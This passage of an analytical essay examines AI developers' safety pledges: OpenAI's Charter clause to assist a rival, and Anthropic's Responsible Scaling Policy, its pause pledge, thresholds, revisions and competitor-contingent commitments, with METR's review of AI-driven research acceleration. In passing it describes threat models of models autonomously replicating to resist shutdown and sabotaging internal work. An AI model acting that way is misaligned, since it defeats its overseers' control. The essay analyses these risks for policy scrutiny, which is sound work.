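*Their principles*, a Substack essay, counts twelve uses of "AGI" in the Charter and two in the new principles, and calls the clause OpenAI's promise "to lose on purpose" if that was the safer outcome. It concludes that the clause is gone, "not amended". The new document does omit the clause, but the essay overstates the change in OpenAI's commitments. OpenAI still had the full Charter, including the clause, on its website on 24 June 2026, and Altman had not written that the principles replaced it.

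OpenAI has since favoured the new text, describing its work in a public policy agenda of 3 June 2026 as guided by the five principles (OpenAI, 2026). It then had two statements of principle online, one with a promise to stand aside for a rival and one without, and neither the principles nor the agenda's opening statement explained how the two were related. If the newer one replaced the older, OpenAI changed its principles without the explanation it promised in the same document. If it did not, the assist clause is still in force and OpenAI has merely stopped mentioning it.

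Fortune (2026) counted six changes to OpenAI's mission statement in nine years of the company's tax filings, the last of which removed every reference to safety. OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal" of benefiting humanity. The assist clause kept its 2018 wording over the same years, which might mean that the company takes it seriously or that it has had little reason to reread it.

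### What legal force the clause has

For several years the Charter had some legal weight. OpenAI's for-profit arm was then a limited liability company, and its operating agreement put its duty to the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, an analysis of the restructuring plans posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the provision. The assist clause was one of those principles, so if the board had wanted to help a rival, investors would have had a weak case for objecting to lost profits. The provision did not help anyone decide whether a rival had come close, and it gave the public no obvious way to make OpenAI act on the clause.

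The restructuring put that arrangement at risk. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had serious misconceptions about its commitment to its founding principles. But the Forum analysis concluded from OpenAI's plans at the time that the nonprofit would no longer own or control the technology and would only hold a licence to it. A nonprofit in that position would have had little to lend a rival without the company's consent.

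The attorneys general got some of this changed. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit kept control of the new public benefit corporation.

Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) counts 20 concessions in the two states' agreements. The campaigners consider the most important to be a requirement that the company's directors weigh only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, when they make decisions about safety and security. The assist clause is a separate commitment that OpenAI adopted in pursuit of that mission, so this requirement does not by itself oblige anyone to carry the clause out. Directors could decide that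 humanity would benefit more if OpenAI stayed in the race, and many of them probably would.

Much would also depend on whether leaving the race counts as a decision about safety. If it does, the directors must disregard what shareholders would lose. If it counts as a business decision, they may weigh that loss, which would be enormous. OpenAI justified the clause in 2018 by the need for "adequate safety precautions", which is a good argument for treating the decision as a safety matter. No court or attorney general appears to have ruled on the point.

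Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended on a question of timing, so it did not clarify how far the company's early promises bind it. Musk had given about $38 million in the early years and argued that OpenAI's turn to profit broke a charitable trust that his donations had created. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), shows that the jurors never reached the allegations themselves. Musk announced an appeal.

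Even a ruling on the merits might not have addressed the assist clause. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer argued in closing that OpenAI's "founding charter" had required it to share its technology openly and put safety first. That phrase probably refers to OpenAI's 2015 founding documents, since the 2018 Charter said OpenAI expected to publish less of its research over time and came out two months after Musk left the board. His case was about what he was promised as a donor, and the promise to assist a rival came too late to be part of that.

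### The verdict

The November 2023 talks with Anthropic and their collapse should not count as keeping or breaking the promise in the assist clause. Anthropic was a strong competitor, but nobody is known to have claimed at the time that it would probably build AGI within two years, and the talks had another cause.

For 2026 the verdict is *impossible to tell*. The evidence leans towards the trigger not having been met, because critics have shown neither a short forecast for Anthropic in particular nor a lead over OpenAI's unreleased models, and they need both. But the facts that would settle the question are private, and OpenAI has not assigned anyone to examine them. *Withdrawn before it was met* would become the better description if OpenAI took the Charter down or confirmed that the five principles had replaced it. Outsiders could then confirm the withdrawal, but they would have to take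 OpenAI's word that the condition had not been met first.

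## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's pledge concerned how dangerous its own models were and whether its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic could investigate both by testing, whereas applying OpenAI's assist clause requires forecasting a competitor's progress. Anthropic also wrote down in some detail what it would do if the results were bad.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It was the first policy of its kind from any company, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research organisation GovAI. Eleven other companies have since published similar policies.

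### The levels and the promise

Anthropic sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The higher the level, the stricter the protections. The forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* reproduces the announcement, which described the levels roughly as follows:

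- ASL-1 systems pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe. A program that only plays chess is an example.
- ASL-2 systems show early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving instructions for a bioweapon, but the instructions are too unreliable to use or no better than what a search engine finds. Anthropic placed its own model, Claude, here.
- ASL-3 systems substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or show a low-level ability to act autonomously.
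- ASL-4 and above had no definition yet, because Anthropic thought them too far off. It committed to writing the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3.

Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures. It wanted the prospect of a pause to motivate staff to solve safety problems, since they would have to do so before training the next model. It also assured customers that the policy would not disrupt the products they already used.

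Anthropic later dropped the word "implicitly". The 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which most readers would take as a promise to stop.

### Where the thresholds lay

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic used "ASL" only for sets of safeguards, having previously used it for models as well. A separate list of capability thresholds now determined which set a model needed. By version 2.2, in May 2025, the list had four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development (AI R&D).

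| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic would need |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | ASL-3 protections against both misuse and theft |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic had not yet specified |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 protection against theft, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals |
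| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 protection against theft, and probably a written case |

Anthropic gave a numerical definition of "dramatically". It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power behind the best models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and that improvements after pre-training contributed a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if it produced two years of this growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks, but listed them among the abilities to keep investigating.

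Anthropic also placed the burden of proof on itself. Before it could treat a model as safely below a threshold, it had to map the likely ways the model could cause harm, run tests that gave strong evidence the model lacked the necessary skills, and try hard to draw those skills out, including from versions without safety training. It also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If it could not make that case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It expected that, for a substantial period, it might be unable either to show that its models were close to a threshold or to rule out the danger.

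This is a good answer to the problem of late warnings because doubt alone could trigger the rule, though the rule set no threshold for how much doubt was enough.

### What had to happen if safeguards were not ready

The ASL-3 protections consisted of a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard required Anthropic to show that its defences against misuse could withstand persistent attempts to get dangerous help from the model. The security standard covered theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's filters. Anthropic expected meeting the security standard to take 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

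If a model needed these protections and Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, versions 2.0 to 2.2 provided for four kinds of response:

1. *Interim measures.* The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve substitutes that gave the same level of assurance but were faster or simpler. Anthropic might block certain answers, switch to a weaker model for certain subjects, or move the weights to an isolated network.
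2. *Withdrawal.* If substitutes could not adequately reduce the risk of misuse, Anthropic would take the model out of service and offer one below the threshold until it met the deployment standard.
3. *Deletion.* If substitutes could not adequately reduce the risk of theft, Anthropic would delete the weights.
4. *A halt to training.* Anthropic would not train a model as capable as, or more capable than, the one that needed ASL-3 security. It would compare the new model with the old one during pre-training and pause when the new one caught up.

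The halt to training was the most precisely defined of these. Anthropic defined "comparable" in terms of effective compute, which expresses a performance gain as the extra computing power that would have produced it. The pause would begin when the new model reached the same effective compute as the old one, so a run planned to end at four times that level would have had to stop about a quarter of the way through.

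Two footnotes narrowed the pledge. Under one, Anthropic could resume training once it had met the security standard, even if it had not met the deployment standard. If it could protect its model weights from theft but could not stop users from getting weapons advice, it would have had to restrict the product but could still have trained its successor. Under the other, Anthropic would choose the interim measure that changed the customer's experience least, provided it was safe enough.

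Anthropic also tied the check to pre-training, so the check would probably have missed some of the gains from post-training. Anthropic did not expect to go far down the list, and wrote that withdrawal and deletion "should rarely be necessary".

### The exit clause

In a footnote to the rules for changing the policy, Anthropic wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer were to "pass, or be on track to imminently pass, a Capability Threshold" without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate.

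The footnote does not mention a pause, but lowering the safeguard requirement would have ended one, because a pause was due only while the required safeguards were missing. Anthropic did not say who would judge a rival's protections or what evidence would be enough.

The 2023 version had a much narrower exception. Williams and Freund quote its condition of an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help the defence. Under the 2024 wording, an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards could be enough. Several of Anthropic's rivals might plausibly have met that description, while hardly anyone would have met the 2023 one.

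Anthropic could also amend the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company. A critic commenting on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* saw the power to amend as the real weakness, because Anthropic only had to pause until it changed the policy. The critic called the presentation misleading, though perhaps technically true, and predicted that Anthropic would not wait until its safeguards were sufficient, but thought the other leading developers had clearly worse policies.

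### The five questions

Outsiders could see Anthropic's thresholds but not the evidence on whether a model had crossed them. Anthropic judged how much a model helped with weapons by comparing it with what a person with funding, a year and no expertise could have done using the online resources of 2023, and it acknowledged that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It kept its detailed list of worrying abilities confidential, though it planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes. It promised to publish summaries of its assessments when it released a model. If it kept the model in-house, it expected to send details to a US government body, so the public might have learned nothing.

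The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was below a threshold and whether the safeguards were adequate. They had to inform the board and the Trust before going ahead, but did not need their approval. They might consult outside experts, and probably would in high-stakes cases. The Trust could in principle have become a stronger check, since it was due to choose a majority of the board within four years. When the critic wrote, however, it had appointed one director, although it could have appointed three of the five, and it was down to three members, none with technical expertise in AI.

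Anthropic was unusually clear about what had to stop. It named the product, the weights and the next training run, and its deployment rules covered use by its own employees.

Three things could release the company: adequate safeguards, approved substitutes, and the exit clause. Anthropic itself judged all three.

A breach of the pledge had consequences only inside the company. Staff could report one anonymously, and the Responsible Scaling Officer would tell the board about serious cases. Roughly once a year, an outside firm would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

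Anthropic did confess to small breaches. In the October 2024 entry of the log that Anthropic keeps of the policy, it listed four:

- It had finished a round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy.
- It had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
- It had not designed the tests in one area to show the required safety margin.

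Anthropic considered the added risk minimal in all four cases. It resolved three of them partly by rewriting the rule. Each rewrite may have been sensible, but the pattern would still worry an outsider trying to hold the company to its commitments.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025

The policy came under commercial pressure in mid-February 2025. According to a Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Dario Amodei, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards. The release was days away, and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

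Anthropic's frontier red team, which probes its models for dangerous abilities, was at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California, and tested the model from a hotel room with biosecurity consultants from Gryphon Scientific. Amodei joined by video. The team offered to work 72 hours without sleep to keep to the schedule, but he told them they would not do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic released it a little late, a delay Amodei called "painful".

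Anthropic delayed the release of a finished model but did not pause training. The policy did not require it to do more, because the model turned out to be below the threshold. The episode is some evidence that the process could delay a launch, and that Amodei, who had the most to lose from a delay, was willing to accept a short one. However, the account relies heavily on Amodei, and a week is short compared with the months that a halt might have lasted. The episode also doesn't show what he would have done if the tests had put the model above the threshold.

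### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic came closer to the trigger three months later, when it launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and applied both ASL-3 standards for the first time. It did so because its models' knowledge of CBRN weapons had kept improving and it could no longer rule out the CBRN-3 threshold, as it had for every earlier model. It did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

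Anthropic had failed to prove that the model was safe, which was enough under its own rule. It followed the rule when it could have argued that the model was probably still below the threshold. Williams and Freund describe an incentive to make that argument, since declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would bring burdensome safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic accepted the burden, which was smaller because it had prepared.

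It had been preparing for months. In October 2024 it published a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 defences against misuse, with four layers:

- controls on who could use a version with weaker safeguards
- classifiers (smaller models that screen questions and answers as users write and receive them)
- slower monitoring for anything that the classifiers missed
- a procedure for quickly fixing jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards

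To prevent theft of its model weights, Anthropic planned to end employees' permanent access to them, require several people to approve temporary access, and plant fake weights as a trap for intruders. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the company expected to reach ASL-3 soon and had begun strengthening its safeguards.

Anthropic did not pause, and its policy did not require it to. The policy required a pause only if a model needed ASL-3 protections and Anthropic failed to provide them, and by Anthropic's account only the first had happened. Outsiders could not fully check whether it had provided them, because Anthropic had set no pass mark for the red-teaming meant to show that its defences worked, not even a number of hours. It explained that a principled mark would depend on other factors, such as how quickly it could respond to a jailbreak. That is reasonable as engineering, but the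 lack of a pass mark left the company to decide whether it had met the condition for continuing.

### Whether the conditions moved as they came near

Even so, a sceptic could object that Anthropic kept changing its conditions for pausing. Four changes between 2024 and 2025 support this objection, some more strongly than others.

In 2023 a model could reach ASL-3 by showing low-level autonomy. Anthropic worried especially about autonomous replication, in which a model might earn money and use it to run copies of itself that people would struggle to shut down. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then run further tests and, according to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" ASL-3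 security, which had previously been required.

Anthropic explained in the change log that it had adopted the threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed replication at the level first considered did not call for ASL-3 protections. That may well be right. The same update added a threshold for AI research, which is arguably closer to the real danger, so Anthropic did more than remove an obstacle. But the new threshold was much higher, and the change log included no test results showing how close Anthropic's models already were to replicating. Without those results, the suspicion about timing is hard to prove or dismiss.

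In October 2024 Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, it changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against any "sophisticated" insider, and described the change as a minor revision. A new footnote defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. This definition includes the employees best placed to steal the model.

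Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold. At CBRN-3, the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak is more likely to cause that than a theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. At AI R&D-4, the danger is mostly that AI systems will sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft. The change log in a later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still includes this reasoning.

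The second part is convincing. The first is weaker, because one employee who copied the weights and published them would give a very large number of people a model without safeguards. Anthropic may think that unlikely, but the argument about numbers doesn't show that it is. The change also affected training, because the policy let Anthropic train comparable models only if it met the security standard. If Anthropic could not have met the October wording on 22 May, the new footnote let it avoid choosing between interim measures and a pause. Whether it could have met the wording isn't public.

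The third change received less attention than it deserved, though it is the clearest case of Anthropic giving up a condition shortly before it fell due. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it made progress by defining two thresholds that would need ASL-4 protections, but it also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It reasoned that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels, and that it would be simpler to review the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. When it applied ASL-3 two months later, it had still not written the ASL-4 measures, and Williams and Freund note that it never clearly defined them.

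Anthropic also relaxed its testing rules in 2024. It lengthened the fixed testing interval from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. It also replaced a required sixfold safety margin between a model and the threshold with informal forecasts, saying that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. Both explanations are believable, and publishing a change log with a reason for each change is good practice because it lets outsiders at least argue about the changes.

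Anthropic had warned in 2023 that the policy was an early version and would need rapid correction, but almost any weakening can be described as a correction. A fixed notice period would have helped, because Anthropic promised only to publish changes before they took effect and could therefore change a standard days before relying on it.

### Never put to the test

Another case arose under version 2.2 when Anthropic announced on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. On a strict reading, the rule that applied to Opus 4 would have required Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed unless it could show in full that it had not been. Anthropic kept to its finding and published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had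 promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to do for its most capable models. The report covered much of what AI R&D-4 would have required, and ASL-3 security was already in place, so the decision probably made little practical difference and no pause was at stake.

The pledge never led to a pause. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards when it could no longer rule out a danger, as the pledge required, and there is no public sign that a model ever needed safeguards the company lacked. It did not have to invoke the exit clause either. In the July 2026 edition of the policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation in which one developer pauses while others go on without strong protections "has not yet arisen".

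The pledge seems to have had some influence. Anthropic counts the pressure the old policy put on its staff among the policy's successes, and the months of preparation before Opus 4 support this. It is much less certain that Anthropic would have paused. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely, and they point out that the exit clause had always made the commitment conditional.

Anthropic would probably have had difficulty at the next level, which required protection against theft by states. It removed the pledge on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the announcement about Opus 4.6. It had not by then declared that any of its models had reached that level. On the public evidence the verdict is *withdrawn before it was met*, though this verdict depends on Anthropic's own judgement that the safeguards for Opus 4 were good enough.

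## Anthropic's conditions since February 2026, which depend on rivals

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. What it now promises to delay depends mostly on how close and how careful its competitors are.

### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sorts safety measures into two lists. The first contains the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other developers do, and the second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

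The lists differ most at the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer that reaches it make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by powerful states and the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security at about level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, enough to stop most operations by leading state hackers. The developer should also be able to argue that the model has no dangerous goals.

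At the same threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, systematically assess its models' alignment, and publish its findings. It could do all of this and still fall well short of its recommendation. If it does, the new policy requires it to explain why, whereas under the old policy a shortfall in required security would have stopped it from training comparable models.

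It does so in two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic publicly grades but describes as "not hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous Anthropic's models are and why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now both approve Anthropic's Risk Report if the company's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the danger. Previously the chief executive only had to inform them. This gives the Trust something close to a veto. But the reports come months apart, so Anthropic may already be using a model internally when the board and the Trust read about it. The founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of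 the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | New test for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
| 3.2 | 29 April | The Trust can demand outside review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
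| 3.4 | 8 July | Stricter test for automated AI research; at least 200 employees, and no longer all regular-clearance staff, receive fully unredacted Risk Reports |

### The three scenarios

The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A, which Anthropic calls its "competitor-contingent commitments". Each applies only if competitors are in a particular position.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do | What ends the obligation |
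|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed | It makes the argument, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it does | It catches up, as far as it can tell |
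| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match the measure | It has made the effort; the policy doesn't require a delay |

In the lead scenario, Anthropic's obligation starts only when it has "clear evidence" of its lead, but ends as soon as it stops believing in that lead. Anthropic may therefore continue if it is unsure where its rivals stand. Under the old policy, by contrast, doubt about dangerous abilities counted against Anthropic.

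The strong-measures scenario does not apply if even one competitor is careless. Suppose four rivals are close to a highly capable model, and each has an 80 percent chance of being able to show that it has contained the risk. If the chances are independent, there is only a 41 percent chance that all four can do so, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each one. If only three of the four can, Anthropic is not committed to delaying, even if its own protections are the worst of the five.

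Upleveling requires the least of Anthropic, but it may be the scenario most likely to matter in an ordinary year, because it covers any single safety measure and doesn't depend on anyone having a highly capable model. If a competitor published a better filter for weapons questions, Anthropic would have to try to match it. Outsiders could see the filter but couldn't tell whether Anthropic's effort to match it was "significant".

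Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its judgement. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) stated more clearly that the company remained free to pause in other circumstances. By July the policy said Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside Appendix A, though outsiders cannot check whether it keeps a promise to consider something. Anthropic has since used its freedom to pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a six-week delay to its next model, announced in November.

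### How fast is twice as fast?

Two of the three scenarios depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which Anthropic defines as having crossed the threshold for automated AI research and development. In February it set that threshold as the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers, which differ because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

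In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the rate of progress, and gave two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which the rate of progress doubles and AI doing the research is plausibly a major reason.

Anthropic gives an example of doubling the rate of scale-up. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scale-up". Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one. Because growth multiplies from year to year, the result is an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

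Choosing the normal year is harder. In April, Anthropic compared the actual pace with the pace it would have expected without significant help from AI. In July it added a comparison with the fastest progress it had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It also required that continuing the trend seem "likely" to lead to still greater acceleration, where "could" had been enough in April.

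The July wording is harder to satisfy than April's. If growth in computing power slowed, the yearly scale-up without AI researchers might fall from ninefold to fourfold. If their help raised it to 16-fold, that would be double the expected pace, because it fits two years of fourfold growth into one, and it would pass the numerical part of the April test. It would still fail the July test, which requires doubling the earlier ninefold pace, to 81-fold.

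Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it wants to detect the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the overall pace may stay steady. The distinction is reasonable, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the revision took effect a week before the date at which Anthropic assessed its models for its next Risk Report, and outsiders can't tell whether the April wording would have led to a different answer.

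### Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists the new threshold among the changes since the previous report. The company concluded that its pace had increased by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit testing group, read an unredacted version and was less sure. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

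The disagreement was over a very small difference. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a newsletter article credited to Nicholas Zinner and a bot, quotes many of the relevant documents. It reports that METR calculated from the private report's own figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

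METR published a broader investigation the same day. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The interval includes values below and above the threshold of two, so this measurement alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless read the findings as showing that the company already had. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes her comment and notes that the acceleration looks weaker if only public models are counted.

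Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that revealing them might help other developers go faster. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

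Anthropic first gave its answer in a share prospectus, which warned investors on 2 November that the company might "imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. In the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the amendment, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

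The two statements are compatible because the test allows Anthropic to count acceleration that it expects but has not yet observed. Acting on a forecast is sensible, since the research behind faster progress is already over by the time benchmark scores show it. But this leaves a gap in Appendix A, because "highly capable" describes a model and the threshold can now be about a trend. The November filing therefore doesn't establish that any existing model is highly capable. It does suggest that Anthropic expects to have one, which would satisfy half of the lead scenario if the wait is short enough to count as "imminently." Anthropic gave no date and did not name the models it had in mind.

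One fairly firm consequence of crossing the threshold is that Anthropic must get a full outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and contains redactions that would keep a reader from judging its conclusions. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but not confidential details, so the public may again learn that experts disagree without learning why.

### Why a lone pause might fail

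Anthropic changed its approach because it thinks the danger depends on what the whole industry does. If one developer stops to improve its safeguards and others carry on without good ones, the least careful developers set the pace of development. The developer that stopped also loses the ability to study the most advanced models and to influence how others build them. The world might then be less safe than if that developer had continued.

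Whether a conditional promise solves this problem depends on what the developers want. Suppose two firms must each choose to pause or continue, and each scores the outcomes from 0 to 5 based on its own view of its profits and the world's safety. The scores below are invented. If the other firm pauses, a firm in the *cautious pair* prefers to pause too, while a firm in the *racing pair* would rather continue and take the lead.

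| This firm | The other firm | Score in the cautious pair | Score in the racing pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 4 | 4 |
| Continues | Pauses | 3 | 5 |
| Pauses | Continues | 0 | 0 |
| Continues | Continues | 2 | 2 |

Even two cautious firms may keep going, because each fears being the only one to stop. If a firm puts the chance that the other will pause at *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pausing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Suppose one firm promises, "We will pause if you do." The other firm then gets 4 if it pauses and 2 if it continues, so it pauses. The first firm has no reason to break its promise, because it would get 4 by pausing and only 3 by continuing.

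The same promise does not work in the racing pair. Once the other firm has paused, the firm that made the promise can score 5 by breaking it. The other firm expects this and does not pause, so both end up with 2. Both would prefer 4, so a promise that a court or regulator could enforce would help them. A voluntary policy that the company can rewrite is much weaker.

The table also shows why Anthropic might not want to go back to an unconditional pledge. If the two firms are cautious, an unconditional pledge also works, because a firm that is certain its rival will pause prefers to pause too. If they are racing, the firm that made the pledge gets 0. A developer that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces has good reason to attach a condition, as the old policy did in its exit clause.

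However, Appendix A promises less than the example does. Anthropic commits to matching its competitors' protections once *all* of the relevant competitors have strong ones, but not to pausing if they pause. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could wait for the others to go first. Anthropic's main answer is that it intends to invest in visible demonstrations of its own safety, which would give others something to respond to.

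Anthropic's argument also assumes that competitors would keep going at full speed if it stopped. They might slow down, because a leader's public pause could embolden regulators and worried employees elsewhere, and because followers would have fewer of the leader's releases to learn from. Amodei (2026) accepts part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that a leading company can pull others towards better practices with more force, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A footnote adds that a company that isn't in the lead can still pull others this way, though with less force. If that is right, losing the lead would harm Anthropic less than the case against a lone pause suggests.

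Evidence about which table fits the industry is mixed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for a slower pace, as The Indian Express reported, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. A firm in either pair might support a slowdown in principle, since doing so requires no sacrifice.

### Whether Anthropic can ever be clearly ahead

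The lead scenario comes closest to the old pledge, because it requires Anthropic to delay for safety even if nobody else does. But it seems unlikely to apply while the leading companies are only months apart, since a rival three months behind will have a comparable model "soon" on any ordinary reading. Anthropic has not said how long "soon" is or how big a lead has to be to count as significant.

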